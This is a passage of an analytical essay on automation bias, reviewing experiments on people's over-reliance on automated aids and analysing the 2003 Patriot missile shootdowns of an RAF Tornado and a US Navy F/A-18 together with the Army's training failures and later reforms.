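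Over all 100 events, the students with the automated aid did better by five events than those without it. Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the participants without automation outperformed the others, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The aid prevented about eleven mistakes on ordinary events and added about six on the events where it failed. Its overall advantage may have been larger, because the other group's total appears to include full credit for the six events with wrong instructions, which those students never received.

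*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) argued that the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The results are a good reason to worry about the events an aid misses, but not to remove the aid. But an army would be right to refuse an aid if the extra mistakes made with it were shelled schools and the mistakes it prevented were late reports.

Because students working for course credit may be less careful than professionals, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick ran a 1998 experiment with airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots made both kinds of error too. Some also wrongly remembered seeing cues that would have confirmed what the automation indicated. An investigator who relied on their sincere recollections would have concluded that they had checked, as with the crew of the Vincennes.

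### Camouflaged soldiers and retargeted missiles

Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues studied aids for combat identification, the task of working out whether a possible target is friendly. Armies were developing devices that send a signal to a vehicle or soldier and identify it as friendly if it replies. In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet's team showed about 90 students photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while the others had an aid that was right about 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. At every level of accuracy, the students with an aid followed wrong advice more often than they rejected good advice.

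In later experiments, most students initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant. Yet when they could choose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's, many chose their own, even after learning that the aid had made fewer mistakes. Dzindolet and her colleagues suggested that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember a machine's errors. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), they found that students who had seen an aid make mistakes distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters explained why it might err. But the explanation also raised trust in a poor aid. Jovchevski and colleagues note that it did so even when students knew that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had.

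The same person can therefore show automation bias and algorithm aversion with the same aid. Accepting an answer on the screen takes little effort, but when people choose in advance whose answers will count, they think of past mistakes. Dzindolet's students were not soldiers, and they were looking for a person in a photograph, not deciding whether he was an enemy. Her results are therefore better evidence of how people use advice than of how often a gunner would fire on his own side.

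Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT and a former US Navy pilot, applied the concept to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued mainly from earlier experiments and accidents and gave no new error rate. She accepted a high degree of automation for rigid tasks in which the system seldom fails, but advised against it for military command and air traffic control, where conditions keep changing and designers cannot foresee every case. According to Cummings, people given a computer's solution tend to disregard contrary information or not look for it, and time pressure makes this worse.

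*Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, distinguishes two roles for a human operator: management by consent, in which the system waits for the operator's approval, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes the decision in time. An inattentive operator delays the action under management by consent but permits it under management by exception.

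The same chapter describes an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles that they could redirect in flight. Their performance and their grasp of the situation declined markedly when they supervised 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, whether new targets arrived quickly or slowly. This happened even though they gave only high-level instructions and did not steer any missile by hand. An army therefore cannot assume that an officer who reviews 12 recommendations carefully will review 16 as carefully.

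Cummings and colleagues compared two ways of helping military planners match missiles to missions. One listed detailed information with little filtering, and the planners found it too much work. The other used graphics and a search algorithm to narrow the options, but the planners felt it gave them too little detail to understand the problem fully. The results were preliminary, but they illustrate a difficulty with simplifying displays, because officers often need the detail that tires them in order to catch mistakes.

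### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. Psychologists have called people "cognitive misers" for tending to put no more thought into a decision than it seems to need. A person who follows the aid can skip checking the gauges, and usually nothing bad happens.

Skitka investigated whether people skip the gauges or read them and give them too little weight. She gave 70 students 18 versions of an emergency in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each version stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and the students chose which engine to shut down. On average they favoured neither source, and when one was more reliable, they mostly followed it. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people never look at the other evidence.

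This is encouraging, because an army can show an officer evidence more easily than it can change how much weight she gives it. But the students had no joystick and no time limit, and they had an exact accuracy figure for each source. Officers rarely have such figures, such as 80 per cent for their software and 90 per cent for their map.

In one further version of the experiment, 61 students had to decide whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed. They tended to side with whichever source recommended the shutdown, and more so if a failure to act could release radiation. In another version, 69 students drove a car that might be overheating, and they preferred to stop only where stopping was safe. Some apparent deference to computers may therefore be a preference for action, since aids usually recommend doing something. Skitka's results suggest that experimenters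 should sometimes have the aid recommend waiting. They do not imply that officers will prefer to fire, because firing is usually the more dangerous choice.

A second explanation is that people treat the computer as an authority, but the evidence for this is mixed. Students in the flight experiment who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. As a group, they also underrated the aid, guessing that its instructions were correct about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. People can evidently follow a machine without a high opinion of it. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again found a connection between commission errors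 and belief in the computer's superior judgment, but they considered the connection fairly weak.

Competing tasks also draw attention away from the evidence. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when they also have manual work to do, and argued that much of what looks like biased judgment begins with where people direct their attention. In the flight experiment, however, students with an aid did no better at the joystick task than students without one, and found the session just as difficult. If they were saving effort on the gauges, they did not visibly use it elsewhere.

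David Lyell and Enrico Coiera examined how much automation bias depends on competing tasks in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity*, published online in 2016. From 890 papers they selected 40 in which people could have checked the automation and done the task themselves. They found automation bias even among people with a single task, typically when they had to make a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. An officer with nothing else to do may still accept a recommendation if checking it means comparing six databases.

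Finally, people may feel that the computer shares their responsibility. Researchers have long known that people put in less effort in groups. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors detecting flashes on a screen as people working alone. A computer may have a similar effect. In the flight experiment, commission errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with participants' agreement that the aid let them off-load responsibility, though they gave this answer too after the event.

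These causes can operate together, and an error count does not distinguish them. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests one cause for errors that arise in several ways. They warn that the usual responses, training and new procedures, will not address every cause. For example, training about trust in computers will not help an officer who fails to check because verification takes ten minutes and she has only two.

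### How reliability hides errors

People who use a very reliable aid see few errors and often find that checking was a waste of time, whereas an aid that is wrong half the time keeps them alert. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations a day will meet two or three errors a day if the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, but only one about every 20 days if it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. By then she has approved a thousand recommendations, nearly all of them correct, and has learned to repeat what worked before without checking, much as Luchins's students did from their practice problems.

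Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as a feedback loop. Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next check seems more reasonable, but noticing a failure can restore her attention. In an earlier experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people caught far fewer failures when an aid's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Consistency alone seems to make people watch less closely, so an army cannot judge the danger from the average accuracy of its software.

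A more reliable aid can be safer even if it makes the officer less vigilant. Suppose that in 1,000 cases one aid makes 50 errors and the officer catches 30, so 20 get through. A better aid makes ten errors, but the officer has relaxed and catches only two. Eight get through, less than half as many, although she now catches 20 per cent of the errors instead of 60. The better aid is worth having, but the army can no longer claim that the officer is much of a safeguard.

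### When deferring is sensible

Following a machine without checking can be the best policy. Suppose each case has only two possible answers, an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and an officer working alone is right in 800. Overriding the aid then produces the right answer exactly when the aid is wrong.

| What the officer does | Aid's errors she accepts | Sound recommendations she overrides | Total errors |
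|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always follows her own judgment | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Overrides selectively and well | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Overrides too readily | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The figures in the second row apply if her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. She would then be right in 40 of the 50 cases the aid gets wrong (80 per cent) and wrong in 190 of the 950 it gets right (20 per cent).

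She and the aid would therefore disagree 230 times, and the aid would be right in 190 of them. Disagreement alone is a poor reason for her to override it, even if she feels sure. To do better than the aid, she has to know something that distinguishes the 40 cases where it is wrong from the 190 where it is right, such as the date on a list or a playground in the drone picture.

An officer's total errors are 50, minus the errors she catches, plus the sound recommendations she wrongly overrides. Selective overriding helps only if she catches more errors than she introduces. The officer in the third row catches 30 and wrongly overrides 10, which leaves 30 errors. The officer in the last row also catches 30 but wrongly overrides 60, which leaves 80 errors, so she would have done better by never overriding the aid. For an officer who catches 30 errors, overriding helps only if she wrongly rejects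 fewer than 30 of the 950 sound recommendations, or about 3 per cent.

The calculation changes if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose every error by the aid would approve fire on a protected site, every wrong override merely delays a legitimate mission, and the army considers the first ten times as bad. Always following the aid then causes 500 units of harm, while the officer who overrides too readily causes 260. Her caution is clearly worthwhile, but it would not be if the delays also left soldiers under fire and led to deaths.

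The students in the flight experiment got an average of 88.67 events right with an aid that was right on 88. They did about as well as if they had followed it every time, and better than the students without it. But their gauges and map were never wrong, so careful checking could in principle have brought them close to 100. Deference is a more serious failure when people have good evidence to check the aid against. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational if a system reliably outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or could verify only in an unreasonably long time.

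### Weak and strong automation bias

In *Philosophy & Technology*, Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias by how the person treats contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person follows the computer without consulting readily accessible evidence. In strong automation bias, the person attends to the evidence but follows the computer anyway. Officer D, who approves by habit with the playground on the next monitor, shows the weak form. He would show the strong form if he saw the playground, thought it might be a school, and still approved because the display read "clear".

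On their account, evidence is accessible if someone with the right training could recognise it as contradictory with reasonable effort. A file on the network does not count if finding it would take an hour. They also exclude errors that arise because an army has given its operators an unreasonable workload.

Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017) in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple cases, wrong computer advice raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

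Evidence for the strong form of automation bias comes from Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts abandoned their own estimate for the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

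Jovchevski and colleagues address the objection that an expert who doubts her own estimate may be sensible to adopt a better-performing machine's. They argue that her confidence does not settle whether her trust is justified. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and they would judge this by whether the resulting decisions are right. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but is not confident. He knows the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants, but he defers to it because it has usually been right. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they argue, it was biased despite his low confidence.

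The loan example is persuasive evidence of automation bias because the officer knew a specific reason to distrust the system in that case. Bad results alone are weaker evidence. The officer in the calculation who defers in all 230 disagreements will be wrong in 40 of them. Those 40 errors might look like strong automation bias because she had seen her own evidence each time, but without further information, deferring was her best policy. The 38 harmful changes in the pathology experiment might also reflect a reasonable policy of deferring, although the 29 helpful changes hardly suggest that deferring improved accuracy overall.

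An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the machine's reputation. Players in a trust game used a partner's record to judge how likely the partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The stakes were small, but the AI label seems to have led people to act against their own reading of the evidence.

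The weak and strong forms call for different criticism and probably different remedies. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence in a high-stakes job. A person who shows the strong form has been attentive, but in their view she fails by giving up the judgment her role requires. They distinguish both forms from deference that institutions encourage, citing a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced their personal and professional risk. An officer who expects blame only when she overrides the computer has the same incentive to defer, whatever she thinks of its advice.

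Researchers still know less about the strong form. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who look at contradictory readings give them too little weight or fail to take them in. Skitka's scenarios suggest that people weigh evidence fairly once they notice it, but the trust game suggests that they sometimes don't. Putting the drone picture on the main screen should help an officer who never looks at the next monitor, but it may do little for one who looks at the picture and still trusts the word "clear".

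### Early remedies

In the 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

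Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs of students were as likely as students working alone to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. Skitka reports that the experiment had 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring, and the one in the role of co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to simulate other duties. Both watched the same screen with the same aid, as several people on the Vincennes had listened to the same voice circuit. A second reviewer who sees different evidence, or who answers before seeing the aid's recommendation, might do better.

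The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Students taught only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those taught that they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59. None of the training reduced omission errors. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but this made no difference either.

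A reminder that accompanies every message does not indicate which message is wrong. Learning how the errors arise gave the students something more specific to look for, at least when an instruction prompted them. It could not help them as much with an event that came without a prompt.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, used planted errors to teach people as well as to test them, letting them experience the aid's failures during training instead of only hearing about them. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice. They still checked less than they should have, and the training did not rule out commission errors.

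Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with both experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", since Skitka's best-trained group still followed more than two of six wrong instructions. The review also upheld several older findings: both experts and novices show the bias, as do teams and individuals, and people show more of it when an aid recommends an action than when it gives information to support their own analysis. In medicine, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled trials of decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice.

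Lyell and Coiera were more cautious about the research as a whole, because studies measured automation bias in different ways and few reported whether errors were significantly more frequent than in a control group without an aid. Many experimenters also counted the bad advice that people accepted but not the good advice they rejected. Skitka gives only omission and commission errors for the training experiment, so it is unclear whether the students who followed fewer wrong instructions had become better at recognising them or just more willing to ignore the aid.

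## The Patriot missile crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot system could find, classify and fire at a target with very little human help, and the crews' training had taught them to trust it. Laboratory experiments had shown how often students follow a faulty automated aid, but the Patriot investigators had to explain how an army came to rely on one in combat.

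### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where a crew of two runs the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar tracks an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The classification depends on how the object flies and whether it answers a radio interrogation with the right code. Allied aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4.

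John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he explains that the computer leaves the crew to add any information from outside the system, judge whether the target is hostile, and apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Cummings and her colleagues called these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

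Hawley criticises the automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, because the crew has few ways to influence a decision without taking over completely. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

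Investigators disagree about how long a crew has to decide. For the first of the two shootdowns, the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry put the time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may have started counting at different moments, but neither explains the figure. In a minute, the crew could have asked the battalion a question if the radio worked, whereas ten seconds would barely have been enough to read the screen.

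### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in Britain), an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board's findings. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the contact and got no answer. Everything they saw met the criteria for such a missile, so they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

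The Tornado had not answered because its transponder had a fault, probably a failed power supply, which gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the board thought made the accident more likely.

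The crew's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach the battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to engage early, because a crew that waits to be sure may not survive if the missile is real.

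US Central Command, which ran the war, also found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

This crew probably did not show automation bias in the strict sense, because they had very little evidence against the computer's classification. The transponder was silent, the Mode 1 codes were missing and the crew had no access to the wider air picture. They could have waited for more evidence, but their doctrine discouraged it. Their position was much like that of the officer in the orchard example whose brigade orders her to approve every "clear" within ten seconds.

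### The Hornet near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, some units switched their launchers to standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to check each target again.

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, flew an F/A-18C Hornet from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, he listed avoiding American Patriot missiles among his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April a Patriot shot him down near Karbala, south of Baghdad, and killed him.

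Hawley gives the fullest public account. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

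Other accounts differ. According to a summary of the military investigation reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries mistook the aircraft itself for an incoming missile, and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not explain which procedures they violated or why. Hawley's own 2007 report also describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, which is hard to reconcile with his later version. The false track would explain why he doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft, but the public evidence does not show which account is correct.

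The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His objection is stronger for the launch than for the failure to abort. Judging that failure depends on what the director could see in the seconds after launch, which remains secret. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished. Press reports collected with Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quote him as saying that he did not hold the young men responsible.

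### Separating the causes

The table sorts the known causes of both shootdowns. For the F/A-18 it follows Hawley's account of 2017.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad | The system treated interference as a ballistic missile |
| Identification signals | The aircraft's transponder failed and the battery had no Mode 1 codes | Probably irrelevant, because the system was not aiming at the aircraft |
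| Organisation | Communications equipment was missing, and doctrine favoured early fire | Units improvised a safeguard while leaving the system in automatic mode |
| Crew judgment | The crew accepted the classification, within the rules | The director misjudged what his order would do, and nobody aborted the missile |

The RAF board found that a Mode 4 reply from a working transponder would have prevented both the classification and the engagement of the Tornado. By Hawley's account, a working transponder would not have saved White, so fixing only the transponders would have prevented one of the two accidents.

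The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war. Many training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had made the effort to fix it. It also criticised the poor exchange of data between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft, which could leave a battery "very much alone". In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and fired on it.

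The panel's main criticism of Patriot itself was that its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

A crew could have good reasons to trust the system and still be wrong to do so. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles and probably destroyed every one. They shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the total. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a very rare mistake accounted for a large share of the firings. A crew who knew only that the system rarely made mistakes would have underestimated the chance that the next "missile" was a friendly aircraft. The sortie figure is a rough guide,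 because many of those aircraft never came near a battery.

### What the Army's board said about training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

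The Army board's full report is classified, so its criticisms are known mainly from the passages Hawley quotes. The board accused the Army of training crews in "rote drills" instead of "high-level judgment". It also described a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. It judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

According to Hawley, the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to move and set up a battery. Drill suits moving and setting up because the steps are the same every time. In an air battle, the same symbol can stand for a missile, a friendly aircraft or nothing at all, so a crew can carry out every step correctly and still fire at the wrong thing.

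The Army also measured the wrong skill. Crews qualified for operations by passing a test called Table VIII. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams for Air*, report that specialists often called it a "learners permit", good enough when things are what they appear to be. But units and commanders took passing it as proof that a crew was ready for combat.

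Crews lacked some information that good judgment could not have replaced. Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but Hawley found that operators' training and procedures did not reflect this. The Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in its crews after 1991. Hawley therefore assigns most of the responsibility to the designers, testers, trainers and commanders who made these decisions over many years.

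Hawley was not a neutral observer, because he had warned against relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right. He also relied on documents and interviews after the event, which cannot measure how much the training contributed. But the RAF board reached a similar view of the training. The Ministry of Defence reports that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. The British and American investigators shared information, so their conclusions are not entirely independent.

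### Drill and expertise

Hawley and Mares distinguish routine expertise, which lets a crew handle ordinary situations reliably, from adaptive expertise, which lets it cope with situations that do not fit the routine. They think crews need to master the basics through drill first, but object that the Army stopped there.

They use Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour to explain why. Drill covers the skills and the rules, but working out whether the computer has made a mistake requires knowing how it produces its answers. They call this knowledge a mental model, an understanding of how the parts of a system fit together that lets a person predict what an action will do.

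The F/A-18 shows the difference better than the Tornado. Bringing launchers to ready is a simple procedure, and the batteries carried it out correctly. To see the danger, the director had to connect the procedure with the automatic mode and a missile track already on the system. More practice at bringing launchers to ready would only have made the batteries fire sooner.

Hawley and Mares recommend developing such understanding through long practice on difficult cases with an expert who explains what went wrong. They cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. This is a general rule of thumb, not a measurement of Patriot crews, but it suggests that the Army's personnel system was part of the problem, since it often moved soldiers to other jobs before they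 could become proficient.

The exercises also have to stay unpredictable. Hawley and Mares estimate that after about three uses trainees recognise a scenario and start to play it as a game. They also warn against simply adding the events of 2003 to the syllabus, because the next failure may look different. A crew that has rehearsed its response to one false ballistic missile may have learned only to follow a longer set of steps.

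### Why the supervisor needs to know more

According to Hawley, Patriot's developers assumed that a more automated weapon could be operated by less skilled crews, and they expected automation to reduce the need for training.

He argues that it does the opposite. The operator of an older system such as Hawk, Patriot's predecessor, made most of the decisions himself, which gave him constant practice at judging targets. A Patriot operator in automatic mode mostly watches. But he has to overrule the computer when it is wrong, so he must judge targets as well as the Hawk operator did and also know how the software classifies them and where it tends to fail. He gets less practice at all of this. The cases that need him are also the hardest, because the computer handles the easy ones correctly.

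Hawley and Mares call this a catch-22. An army automates a task because the machine does it better than a person, then relies on the person to notice when the machine does it badly. If the person cannot, the weapon is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

Hawley later came to doubt that training could solve the problem. In 2017 he wrote that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system was in many respects an unreasonable expectation, and that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job. This weakens the case for his own remedy, at least for the final seconds before firing, when even an expert cannot use evidence that is not on the screen.

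Expertise could still have helped before any target appeared. A crew who understood the classification rules might have realised that a battery without Mode 1 codes or a proper link to its headquarters had no good way to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder. They could then have pressed for the codes or asked for stricter rules on firing, which would have helped more than faster reactions at 2.48 in the morning.

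Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely. He does not oppose automatic fire in general. If an enemy launches many ballistic missiles at once, a crew that insists on checking each one could be overwhelmed.

### What changed after 2003

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific engagement. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas they defended, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. It was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

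The Army replaced the improvised use of standby with a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Making a launcher ready therefore no longer amounts to an order to fire, as it did for the tactical director. The control does not prevent a crew from consenting to an engagement based on a wrong classification, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did.

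The Army also taught crews that the system could be wrong, showed them how to question its classifications, and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. It developed a fire coordination centre for the battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that more people with a wider view would take part in the decision.

The Army tested the new centre with Post-Deployment Build 6, a software version it had written to correct many of the faults that appeared in Iraq. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for the trial. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the required standard. During the trial, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft, and lost tracks, broken network links and other conditions that could lead to such mistakes were "all-too-frequent".

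This is good evidence that the training had not improved enough, but much weaker evidence about the software. If an undertrained crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, nobody can tell whether a competent crew with the same software would have done so. The organisers also rewrote parts of the test to work around what the soldiers could not do, which probably made the results look better than they were. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators of the new version needed more training than the current standard provided.

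The Army had a procedure for correcting faulty equipment after a trial but none for correcting faulty training. The manager of a weapon programme had to submit a plan to fix any defects, and evaluators tracked the plan's progress. The evaluators could tell the training commands about a problem but judged that they had no authority to demand a plan.

Hawley's team then worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate the training they wanted, using expert instructors and practice with close feedback. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the results were positive and that units became able to buy the extra simulators, but that the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which he considered the most important part. In the same article, he quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who found after a more recent trial that Patriot still required more expertise than the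 Army's training standard. By 2017 training was not much longer, and Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Patriot and Aegis as organisations

In their 2024 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify targets automatically or leave that to the crew, and both can fire on a person's command or on their own under supervision. They argue that the Army's doctrine and training were biased towards the machine, while the Navy preferred human decisions.

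They cite the Army's automatic default, rote drills and culture of trust as evidence. They point out that in the Navy several qualified sailors help identify a target, even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the identification equipment may malfunction and stresses each sailor's responsibility to keep learning. The authors also accept that the Navy's approach did not prevent USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air 655.

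The comparison supports the limited conclusion that organisations with similar technology need not use it in the same way. The Army's use of Patriot also supports this, since the Army advised against the automatic mode in 1984 but had made it the default by 2002.

It is much harder to conclude that the Navy's approach is safer. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time, while the Vincennes faced an aircraft that took about seven minutes to reach it. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may not have the minute or two that a team of sailors can spend discussing a target when time allows, and this was the main uncertainty about the Army's new fire coordination centre. Hawley wrote that the centre would have to be shown both to improve decisions and to do so in time.

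Under a passage of the Navy's manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, sailors are to get more aircraft to look at a target that does not answer correctly, but to assume that it is an enemy if time is short. The Patriot crew likewise assumed that the silent Tornado was an enemy. The two services may therefore have differed least in the situation that mattered most, when a target did not answer correctly and there was little time to decide.

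A few disasters also cannot establish an error rate, because nobody has published how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system tracked in each mode, or how often crews corrected a mistake. After 1988 the Navy spent more than ten years studying how its crews made decisions, and Hawley and Mares report that it decided to train them as teams and teach them to adapt when the usual drill did not fit. Comparing the Navy in 1988 with the Army in 2003 leaves out most of that work.

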